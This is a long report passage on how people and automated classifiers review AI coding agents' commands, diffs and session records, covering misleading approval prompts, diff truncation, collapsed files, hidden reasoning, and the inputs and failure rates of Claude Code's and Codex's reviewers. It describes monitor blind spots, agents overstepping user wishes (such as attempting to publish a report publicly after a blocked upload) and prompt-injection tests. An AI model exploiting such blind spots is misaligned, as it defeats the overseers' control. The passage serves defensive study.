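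Under exact matching, an agent that tests one file and then another has to ask for approval each time, because the argument changes. Reviewers who tire of the repetition may turn the prompts off, as OpenClaw's "yolo" preset does. A slightly too broad permission could then be safer in practice than an exact one, if the exact one leads people to abandon approval altogether.

OpenClaw also makes a compromise for simple text programs by restricting the arguments they can take. According to the May documentation, six programs can run in allowlist mode by default without an entry of their own, including `head`, which prints the beginning of a text, and `wc`, which counts words and lines. They can process text that another program passes to them, but they cannot be given the names of files to open. Users can add `sort`, but OpenClaw blocks its options for writing the result to a file and for starting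 another program. It also refuses long options that it does not recognise. With these limits, a reviewer can learn nearly everything they would want to know from the program's name.

The restrictions required somebody to decide in advance which arguments matter, much as the FTC presumes that certain facts are material. This is necessary for a command like `find`, because permission to run it with any arguments would let the agent delete files with `-delete` as well as list them. A permission that excluded `-delete` would let the agent list files freely but still require a reviewer to approve any use of `-delete`.

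Permission for the first command in a chain should not carry over to the second. In allowlist mode, OpenClaw accepts a chain joined by `&&` only if every command in it has permission. It does not accept redirections or commands that insert the output of another command.

One approval can cover months of scheduled runs. An OpenClaw user can schedule an automation and choose "allow-always" when it first asks for permission. By default, this grant lasts until someone revokes it, so a command that runs hourly would run 8,760 times a year after the user had read the prompt once. With the optional 30-day limit, OpenClaw would ask again after 720 runs. The list of grants shows the exact command, the automation it belongs to and how often it has run. Editing the automation cancels the grant, so the edited version needs new approval.

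OpenClaw's defaults are stricter when nobody answers. A pending request expires after 30 minutes and is treated as refused. If no approval screen is available, OpenClaw denies the command unless the user has chosen otherwise.

### Prompts that name the wrong file

Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that in July 2026 the security group Wiz Research described a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. Several of these products could ask a user to approve a change to one file while the agent changed another. In these cases, the file name in the prompt could be complete and match the stored call, but it led to a different file, which the prompt did not identify.

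The companies disagreed about whether this was a flaw in their products. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as a vulnerability and released fixes, and Cursor also issued a CVE number. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not released fixes when Infosecurity Magazine published its article.

Anthropic disputed that Claude Code's behaviour was a vulnerability. It argued that a user who trusts a folder and then approves an edit is responsible for that decision, which put the case "outside our threat model". This argument has some merit, because Claude Code cannot inspect every project for deception, and a user who trusts a folder of hostile files has already taken a serious risk. Many programs would be unsafe in such a folder, whatever their approval prompts looked like.

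But trusting a folder and approving an edit are separate decisions. Claude Code prompts for approval of individual edits, which would be unnecessary if trusting the folder were enough. The user's answer can apply only to the file they believe the agent will change, and which file will change is about as material as any information about an edit can be. Anthropic's argument would be stronger if the prompt had named the real file and the user had still approved the change.

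Wiz recommended that products work out which file a name leads to before they ask for approval, and that they flag any change outside the project. A program can do both, since it has to find the real file to write to it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in several of the tools, the agent had already found the real location when the prompt showed only the harmless name. The prompt has to show the real destination every time, because a warning about changes outside the project would not cover a misleading name that leads to another file inside it, such as the project's own access rules.

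## Diffs of code written by AI

An agent's edits to a project's files often go through two reviews, one in an editor or terminal while the agent is working and one later in the pull request. In both, the reviewer reads a diff, which leaves out most of the project on purpose. The diff becomes a problem when it also leaves out changed lines, or unchanged lines that the reviewer needs to understand the changes.

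### Edits in an editor or terminal

In a terminal, an agent usually prints the diff for one file and waits for an answer, so a long edit raises the same problems as a long command. In an editor, the agent more often writes its changes directly to the project's files and colours the added and removed lines. The programmer can then keep or undo a single block, a whole file or all the changes.

The "accept all" option, which products label differently, normally covers every pending edit, including edits in files the programmer has not opened. If an agent has changed 40 files and the programmer has looked at five, the programmer can accept the other 35 unread with one click. A setting that accepts edits automatically also covers edits the agent has not yet written.

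Accepting edits in bulk is easier to defend than approving commands in bulk. The programmer can usually undo an edit through version control, and a colleague may read the code again in the pull request. But the agent may run the edited code minutes later, before a pull request exists. The programmer may also expect a colleague to read the code closely, while the colleague assumes that the programmer already has.

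### What a code review page loads

GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code, publishes the limits that determine how much of a diff its pages show. GitHub's *Repository limits* gives these figures for pull requests:

| What the limit applies to | Limit | How the reviewer can see the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Content loaded automatically for one file | 400 lines and 20 KB | By loading it on the page |
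| All content for one file | 20,000 lines or 500 KB | Outside the diff page |
| All content in the pull request | 20,000 lines or 1 MB | Outside the diff page |
| Number of files | 300 | Outside the diff page |
| Images, PDFs and similar files that the page draws | 25 | Outside the diff page |

A file whose lines average more than about 50 characters reaches the 20 KB size limit before the 400-line limit. If its lines average 100 characters, it reaches the size limit after roughly 200 lines.

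A reviewer can get past the automatic limit with a click. If a diff exceeds one of the other limits, GitHub may display parts of it, but "anything exceeding the limit is not shown", and the reviewer has to download the code or open the files elsewhere. Most of GitHub's listed limits also apply to its API, which other programs use to fetch data. An automated reviewer that gets a diff through the API may also receive an incomplete one.

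The limits exist mainly for speed. Pull requests range from one-line fixes to changes across thousands of files and millions of lines, according to GitHub's *The uphill climb of making diff lines performant*, and browsers are slow to display the largest. GitHub's *Improved Commit Diffs* shows that the site was already hiding the diff of any file with more than 300 changed lines in 2010. The average commit (a saved set of changes) then touched about four files and 19 lines, so most reviewers would rarely have encountered the limit.

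In September 2025, GitHub began testing a mode for its pull request page that shows one file at a time and turns on automatically for pull requests with many changes (GitHub, 2025). It also started to raise the limit from 300 files to 1,000. A June 2026 copy of the documentation for GitHub's self-hosted edition still gives 300, so the higher limit may not apply everywhere.

In January, GitHub (2026) made the redesigned page the default and added an experimental mode in which the browser draws only part of a large diff at a time. It warned that searching for text, selecting everything and printing might not work as expected in this mode. A reviewer who searches for a function's name and gets no results could wrongly conclude that the change never uses the function. By February, GitHub (2026) was using this technique only for the largest pull requests.

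Other sites set different limits. GitLab's defaults are 1,000 files and 50,000 lines, and an installation's administrator can raise them. Bitbucket switches to loading files individually once a pull request reaches its limits, according to Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*. The same change may therefore be shown in full on one service and truncated on another.

### A change with 40 files

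Suppose an agent opens a pull request on GitHub that changes 40 files. Thirty-eight are ordinary source files with 60 lines each in the diff. One is a lock file, which records the exact version of every outside package the project uses, and the team has marked it as generated so that it stays collapsed. The last is a new source file of 1,000 lines. Assume the lines are short enough that the size limits don't matter.

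| Files | Lines in the diff | Lines loaded without a click |
|---|---|---|
| 38 ordinary source files | 2,280 | 2,280 |
| 1 lock file | 300 | 0 |
| 1 long source file | 1,000 | 0 or 400 |
| **40 files in all** | **3,580** | **2,280 or 2,680** |

The long file has two possible values because GitHub's wording is ambiguous. The page might load the first 400 lines, or it might hold back the whole file until the reviewer asks for it. The reviewer therefore gets 75% of the lines without a click in the first case and 64% in the second. Counting complete files would overstate how much the reviewer gets, because 38 of the 40 files (95%) are complete.

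The missing part of the diff may well be the most important. If an agent puts a new feature into one new file, that file is the sort that exceeds the automatic limit, while the 38 small edits around it may do little more than connect the feature to the rest of the program.

Even the loaded lines take effort to reach. At 50 lines to a screen, 2,280 lines fill about 46 screens.

A larger change would exceed a display limit that the reviewer cannot bypass by clicking. If the agent had changed 600 lines in each of the 40 files, the diff would have 24,000 lines. At least 4,000 of them, a sixth of the change, would be unavailable on the page.

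### Generated files and folded context

Programs generate many of the files in a modern project, and reviewers have good reasons not to read them line by line. Adding one package can change hundreds of lines in a lock file, mostly version numbers and checksums (long codes for verifying a download) that nobody can check by eye. In the GitLab feature request *Auto collapse diff of generated and less important code*, a user argued that collapsing such files would let reviewers focus on the parts that matter. In the 40-file example, showing the lock file in full would add six more screens of scrolling.

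Teams on GitHub can choose which files to collapse by adding a pattern to a settings file called `.gitattributes` and labeling the pattern `linguist-generated`. GitHub then hides matching files in diffs by default, but reviewers can click to load them. During its preview, the redesigned page did not always hide labeled files. GitHub fixed the problem in December (GitHub, 2025).

A rule that labels files by name or extension can cover too many files. *Automatically Collapse Generated Files in GitHub Diffs*, by the software consultancy thoughtbot, gives an example for the game engine Unity that covers every file ending in `.unity` or `.prefab`. Unity writes these files, but they store decisions that people made in its editor, such as which objects a scene contains and how they behave. The GitLab request proposed collapsing `.resx` files, which can hold the text an application shows to its users.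 If an agent reworded a payment warning in such a file, a reviewer would see only the file's name, with the change collapsed.

Collapsing also relies on the assumption that a program generated the contents. An agent can edit a lock file directly, and the page will still collapse it. A change to the address from which the project downloads a package matters even if it is one line among 300. It is safer to collapse a generated file after running the generating program again and confirming that it produces the same file. The reviewer can then concentrate on the file's inputs, such as the list of packages the agent added, which may still be unsafe even if the file is reproduced exactly.

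The label is set in `.gitattributes`, which is part of the project, so an agent with permission to edit files may be able to change what later reviewers see by default. The edit could be an innocent attempt to tidy up, but a reviewer would want to know about it, so the page should never collapse `.gitattributes`.

Diffs also leave out unchanged code. GitLab's *Changes in merge requests* describes a default view that shows only the changed portions of each file. Without this, a one-line fix in a 5,000-line file would be hard to find. But a changed line can depend on an unchanged one. Suppose an agent adds a line that deletes a customer's record, and the check on the user's permissions is 30 lines further up. If the page hides the check, the reviewer cannot tell whether the new line runs only after the check passes.

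Until September 2025, reviewers on GitHub could comment only on lines near a change, which made it hard to discuss problems involving more distant code. GitHub (2025) then extended comments to any line of a changed file, but not to unchanged files. If a relevant permission check is in an unchanged file, the reviewer has to know that it exists and find it.

### Files at the end of the list

Reviewers may give some files less attention even when the page loads every line. GitHub and the review tool Gerrit list files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a file's place in the list affects its review. Its evidence dates from before agents wrote much code.

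The researchers first collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Only 26,685 of these had a review comment from a person. Files later in the list tended to receive fewer comments, with a modest correlation of −0.20. Test files may explain some of this, since they often come late in the alphabet and attract fewer comments anyway. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for test files, the number of lines changed and the number of people commenting.

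Comments are an indirect measure, because a reviewer can read a file carefully and have nothing to add. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each participant reviewed a Java change of five files, without knowing in advance that the researchers had planted one defect in the first file and another in the last. For some participants, the researchers swapped these two files by renaming them.

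One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at a certain membership level, contrary to the description above the code. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last, a relative drop of about 41%.

The paper's headline figure of 64% is the drop in the odds of finding the defect. The odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who missed it, and they fell from 34/22, or 1.55, to 18/32, or 0.56. A later study of file order misquotes the figure as a defect being 64% more likely to be found in the first file, but the counts give about 69%.

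The other defect was a missing `break`, a statement that stops a program from running on into the next case in a list. 52% of participants who had it in the first file found it, compared with 43% of those who had it in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers recognise a missing `break` as a familiar pattern, whereas they had to compare the description with the code to find the discount defect. If they are right, position matters most for the defects that take the most thought. The experiment had only one defect of each sort, so this is a hypothesis.

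Truncation cannot explain the result, because all five files had between 44 and 63 lines, well within what GitHub loads automatically. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. Yet 77 of the 106 rejected the idea that position had influenced whether they found the discount defect. A reviewer's confidence that they read everything equally well is therefore weak evidence that they did.

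A collapsed file at the end of the list would have both problems. If half of reviewers opened it, and those who did were as careful as the participants in the experiment, only 18% of all reviewers would find a defect like the one in the discount rule.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in later bug fixes. They examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages, and checked whether the next pull request to touch each file fixed a bug. It did for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in position 30. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but the association is very weak. Files that later needed a fix had an average position of 8.95, against 8.58 for the others.

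Rahman and colleagues also used a rough measure. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail", and they assumed that the previous review had missed the bug. By this measure, more than half of the files they examined had a missed bug, which suggests that it also counts a good deal of routine work. These miscounts could hide a stronger effect of position. Differences between files early and late in the alphabet could equally produce a weak association, even if position had no effect on reviewers.

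The number of files may matter more than their order. In the same study, each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%. If that effect compounds, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%. The study updates the evidence on file order, but none of its three research questions concerns whether a person or an agent wrote the code, so it doesn't test whether that evidence applies to agents' work.

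### More changes for each reviewer

The most detailed recent evidence on AI-written pull requests comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software business whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It uses records of 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

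The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026. After the June announcement, the median was 66 lines for AI-authored pull requests and 41 for others. The number of files per pull request stayed about the same. A typical AI-authored change at this company was therefore far below GitHub's automatic limit of 400 lines a file, and a reviewer could have read it without clicking to expand the diff. For most of these pull requests, review was limited by the reviewer's time rather than by the display, though medians do not describe the largest changes, where the display limits matter.

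The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment therefore fell from roughly 44% to 31%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

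Reviewers did not necessarily read AI-written code less carefully than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The company decides which pull requests to label as AI-authored, so the comparison could reflect other differences between the two groups. Still, the results are consistent with reviewers taking AI-written changes seriously but having too many to review.

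Less thorough review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-authored changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes within two weeks. The automated reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for. Reverts and early bug fixes would not reveal a fault that takes longer to surface, such as an access rule that exposes customer records until somebody notices. The researchers treat the results only as evidence against a sudden decline.

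It is uncertain how far the figures apply to other companies. The company paid for AI tools without a usage limit and had many new projects, where the gains in output were largest. He and colleagues regard their estimates of those gains as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. A company where agents write less of the code might have kept more human review.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may go ahead without a human reviewer. Size alone would be a poor criterion, because a harmful change, like the earlier edit to an access rule, can be a single line. But a program can measure size easily, and small changes are usually quick to reverse. A rule based on size would work better if it also depended on which files the change touches, so that any edit to access rules, payments or the review settings themselves went to a person.

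## Records of long agent runs, for human and automated reviewers

A pull request shows what an agent changed, but not which files it read, which commands it ran or whether it sent anything to an outside service. For that, a reviewer has to consult the session record, which can be very long. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

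The record of such a run contains messages, tool calls and results, and may also include reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Suppose a run has 300 tool calls, averaging 200 characters per call and 2,000 per result. The calls and results alone come to 660,000 characters, or about 110,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 7 hours and 20 minutes, slightly longer than the overnight run took. Products therefore show users a much shorter version.

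### What the short version leaves out

Grouping similar steps shortens a record. Claude Code reduces several file reads to a line such as "Read 3 files". According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the page for an unofficial patch, the file names appear while the reads are in progress and disappear when the row collapses. The patch restores them, though for more than three files it shows only the last file's name and a count. The collapsed line is accurate, but it is the same whether the agent opened three test files or two test files and a list of passwords. To see the names, the user has to open the fuller transcript.

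Long tool output may be missing from the conversation as well as from the screen. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered the size at which Claude Code saves a tool result to disk, from 100,000 characters to 50,000. This saves room in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. The full result still exists, but a reviewer has to open a separate file to read it. An agent can also shorten the output before it arrives, and the text it removes is never recorded. In September, Steyert-Woods (2026) reported in *Your CLI docs are too long. Claude stopped reading them* that Claude was reading only the first 40 lines of a help page, which cut off the part on how to use the command.

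When a conversation gets too long for the context window, Claude Code replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Its extension for the VS Code editor puts this summary in a collapsible card labelled "Compacted chat". Claude Code also saves session transcripts as files on the user's machine. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* lists writing to these files among the actions that Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks by default. The rule matters because an agent that could edit its own transcript could remove the evidence of a mistake.

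Reasoning is harder to recover. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, explained on Hacker News in 2026 (as bcherny) that Claude Code had begun to hide reasoning because most people did not look at it. He said the change affected only the interface, not how the model reasons. It also made responses faster, because Claude Code no longer needed summaries of the reasoning. Users can turn the summaries back on, but someone who becomes suspicious after a run probably cannot get the ones that Claude Code skipped.

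Futurism reports that developers have complained about the missing reasoning. One Hacker News user said that the reasoning would often list things the model needed to look up, but the model would then carry on without doing so. When the user could read the reasoning, they could interrupt the agent and send it back to look them up.

The agent's closing summary is usually the shortest account of a run, and the agent chooses what goes into it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, Claude could have ended with "The report is now available to the team", which would have been true but would have omitted that the report was also public. The tool call in the full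 record would still have contained the public address.

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, that each handle part of the task and report back. In March 2026, Anthropic made these reports more concise. The main agent may condense them again for the user, who then reads a summary of a summary. A report is easier to check if its statements can be traced to the record of the run. For example, Anthropic offers an automated reviewer of Claude's work that gives the claim, the evidence and a link into the transcript for each problem it finds.

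### The dispute over collapsed file names

In February 2026, many developers objected when Claude Code stopped listing the path of each file the agent read and began showing only the number of files by default. A Hacker News discussion titled *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* received 574 points, the site's measure of readers' votes, within a day.

Developers had used the file names to catch mistakes early. One chief technology officer explained that files containing the word "payment" could belong to different parts of a business, so he could tell from the first files an agent opened whether it was working on the right part. He wanted to see the names in the first three seconds and then turn to another task. Another developer had often interrupted the agent after seeing which files it chose, and had avoided a lot of wasted work by giving it more context. Several people asked what a user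 was supposed to do with the information that Claude had read two or four files.

These complaints come from people who chose to comment, so they do not show how many users minded. But the objection is strong. Claude Code normally reads project files without asking, so no approval prompt would have shown the file names either. The running display was the user's main chance to notice that the agent was looking in the wrong place.

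Cherny replied that output had grown with the agent's abilities. He wrote that Claude Code could run unattended for less than 30 seconds at its launch, but now often ran for minutes, hours or days. Users had complained of too much output, and a terminal has little room for it. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release. Cherny said that most users preferred it, but he gave no figures.

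He also accepted that the design had "missed the mark" for some users. Anthropic had responded by changing verbose mode, an optional setting that used to show far more detail. Verbose mode now restored the file paths, but users had to press Ctrl+O to see reasoning and subagent output, and the default display stayed collapsed.

This addressed much of the complaint, but some developers rejected the setting because its name led them to expect large amounts of text. One realised only during the discussion that verbose mode had changed. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it, and promised better subagent output in the next release.

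Another user had found that Ctrl+O showed details of only the last four messages and required a second shortcut to see the rest. Cherny said Ctrl+O used to show every message, but drawing that much text made slow terminals stutter. He promised to raise the number to 10 or 20. At 20 messages, a user would still need the second shortcut to check what an agent had read an hour earlier.

When a run reads only a few files, their names take up little more room than a count, so there was a reasonable case for keeping them in the default view. A run that reads 200 files needs a shorter display, but the interface could still name any file outside the project and count the others.

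### Automated review as the default

Anthropic has also reduced how often users see individual actions before they run. Auto mode, which uses a classifier, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic has since extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the next week. It cited several tests, including one in which the classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than people did.

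According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users therefore have fewer chances to check what the agent is doing, and depend more on the record if something goes wrong.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. The classifier reviews most of what remains, mainly shell commands and network requests.

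### What Claude Code's classifier receives

The classifier gets the user's messages, the contents of `CLAUDE.md` (a file of standing instructions) and the agent's tool calls, except read-only ones such as file reads and searches. It gets no tool results. According to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier also doesn't get the agent's own messages or its descriptions of tool calls. For the test command described earlier, a person would therefore see "Run the test suite" next to `npm test`, while the classifier would get only the command.

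This list applies to the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many newer sessions, Anthropic's servers review the actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because they could contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. It also withholds tool results because hostile text usually enters a session through them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive that instruction, but it does receive the command that would send the passwords and can compare it with what the user asked for. A separate program scans tool results for hostile instructions and warns the agent about them.

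When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of cases in which the agent had gone beyond the user's wishes. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

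The classifier does not get tool results, so if an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. When the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's text is in an earlier tool call, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge it. But the text of a script that was already in the project would normally appear only in a tool result.

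In one common case, Claude Code's classifier blocks an action because the classifier's input is incomplete. An agent may propose to delete a folder whose location is stored in a variable, a named value set elsewhere. If the transcript given to the classifier doesn't include that value, the classifier can't determine what the command would delete, so it blocks the command by default. The agent can retry with the actual location written out, which takes little extra work and makes the command clearer to anyone who later reads the record.

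Anthropic has restored selected parts of the missing context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the project's files and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, Anthropic made changes of this kind, and the miss rate across those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Other changes may have contributed, but Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to the added context. Together with the earlier experiment, this suggests that a few well-chosen facts help more than the whole transcript.

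### When a person is asked again

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code shows approval prompts again. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. An agent could have 19 actions blocked, with allowed ones in between, before the user has to decide anything. The user gets a notification of each ordinary block and can approve a retry from a list. But in most sessions the stated reason is only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", so the user has to read the action to judge whether the block was a mistake.

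In auto mode, Claude Code blocks an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it. An unattended run has no prompt to fall back on, so Claude Code leaves the action blocked and lets the agent continue with other work.

Some users keep certain decisions for themselves. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both examples come from Anthropic's promotion of auto mode, and the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often customers avoid it.

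### What Codex's reviewer receives

OpenAI's Codex has a similar option called Auto-review, in which a second agent decides on requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so a person would have made three decisions instead of 720.

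Codex's reviewer gets more varied material than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a "compact transcript" and the exact approval request. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output. OpenAI leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can run read-only checks to find missing context, though it rarely does.

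OpenAI's documentation gives no length limits and does not say whether very long commands or tool results are clipped. The word "exact" suggests that the reviewer gets the whole request, and "compact" suggests that OpenAI shortens or selects earlier material. Codex is open source, so a company that depends on Auto-review can check by reading the code or testing Auto-review with a long command.

Codex stops sooner than Claude Code when denials build up. It ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can then approve a single retry of one denied action. The automated reviewer is told of this approval but can still deny the action again.

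Tool output gives Codex's reviewer more evidence but also exposes it to hostile text. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of artificial cases in which such text led the agent to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. They also found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products, using 72 scenarios with hostile instructions, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. With the automated reviewers switched off, the success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap therefore came from the underlying models, so the test is weak evidence for withholding tool results.

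### Limits of an AI reader

An automated reviewer given an incomplete record has much the same problem as a person shown a shortened prompt, because it cannot tell two different actions apart if they look identical in the record.

Automated reviewers don't get tired. In Anthropic's testing, the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But a model can only take input up to a fixed length, while a person with enough time can read a record of any length. Removing tool results therefore helps by shortening the input as well as by excluding any hostile text they contain. In the example of 300 tool calls, it would cut the input from 660,000 characters to 60,000.

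Compaction can still remove an instruction that the classifier needs. Suppose a user begins a session with "don't push", meaning the agent must not upload its changes. The classifier treats this as a reason to block uploads, but Claude Code does not store it as a rule, so the classifier has to find the message in the transcript at each check. If compaction removes the message, as Anthropic warns it can, the classifier could allow the upload, since it normally permits uploads to the project's own repository. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which does not depend on the transcript.

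Errors can occur even when the relevant text is available. An earlier version of Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to a force push, which can overwrite the history of shared code. The classifier had both the request and the command in such cases, so a longer transcript might not have helped.

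An omission in an automated reviewer's input can also affect far more decisions than one person's mistake. Some people will expand a shortened command, but a classifier whose input leaves out a certain kind of text will lack it in every session with the same setup. Developers can test for this before release by placing a dangerous step at different points in a long record and checking whether the reviewer's input still contains it.

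## How often reviewers catch a harmful action, and what a fuller display changes

Researchers can also test people by planting a dangerous step and recording who notices it. Anthropic ran such a test before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

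Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so 110 commands got past both. If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These figures come from Anthropic's comparison of its own product with the method it was about to replace. The testers were not protecting their own projects, which may have made them careless, but knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%.

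Anthropic did not compare displays of different lengths, so the experiment does not measure how truncation affects how often reviewers catch harmful actions. If the swapped commands looked as dangerous on screen as Anthropic's description suggests, most testers had the relevant information on screen and approved the commands anyway.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the sessions for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm at the level of a production system in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so part of the gap may reflect different users and tasks.

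### Approval fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, a decline in attention as requests pile up, would be expected to produce this pattern. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so people who work through prompts quickly may account for some of the drop.

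Fatigue cannot explain most of the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have been concentrating on their coding task. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, lists such tunnel vision among six reasons why users fail to notice that a compromised agent is deceiving them. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort.

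Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless. The contrast with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they see a danger, but the figures still show that users often push back when Claude asks about the direction of the work.

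Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A fuller prompt cannot help users review commands that no longer trigger a prompt.

People who see fewer prompts are not necessarily more careful with the ones they do see. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided on every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

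The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions, by 20 percentage points. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan compared whole designs and could not isolate the cause.

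Yan's figures imply that participants who decided on every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers did. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers each faced one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to everyday use. A reviewer's success in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how they would do in another.

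### Adding the missing evidence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reviewers decide better when the prompt contains more evidence. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To spot the problem, the reviewer needs to know where the file's contents came from and what the user originally allowed.

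The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. C0 gave a short description of the action, and C1 added the exact arguments of the tool call. C2 also included the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of earlier events. C3 contained the same facts as C2 but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect. In the invoice example, C3 would show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. C3 did not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still had to judge it.

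Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960.

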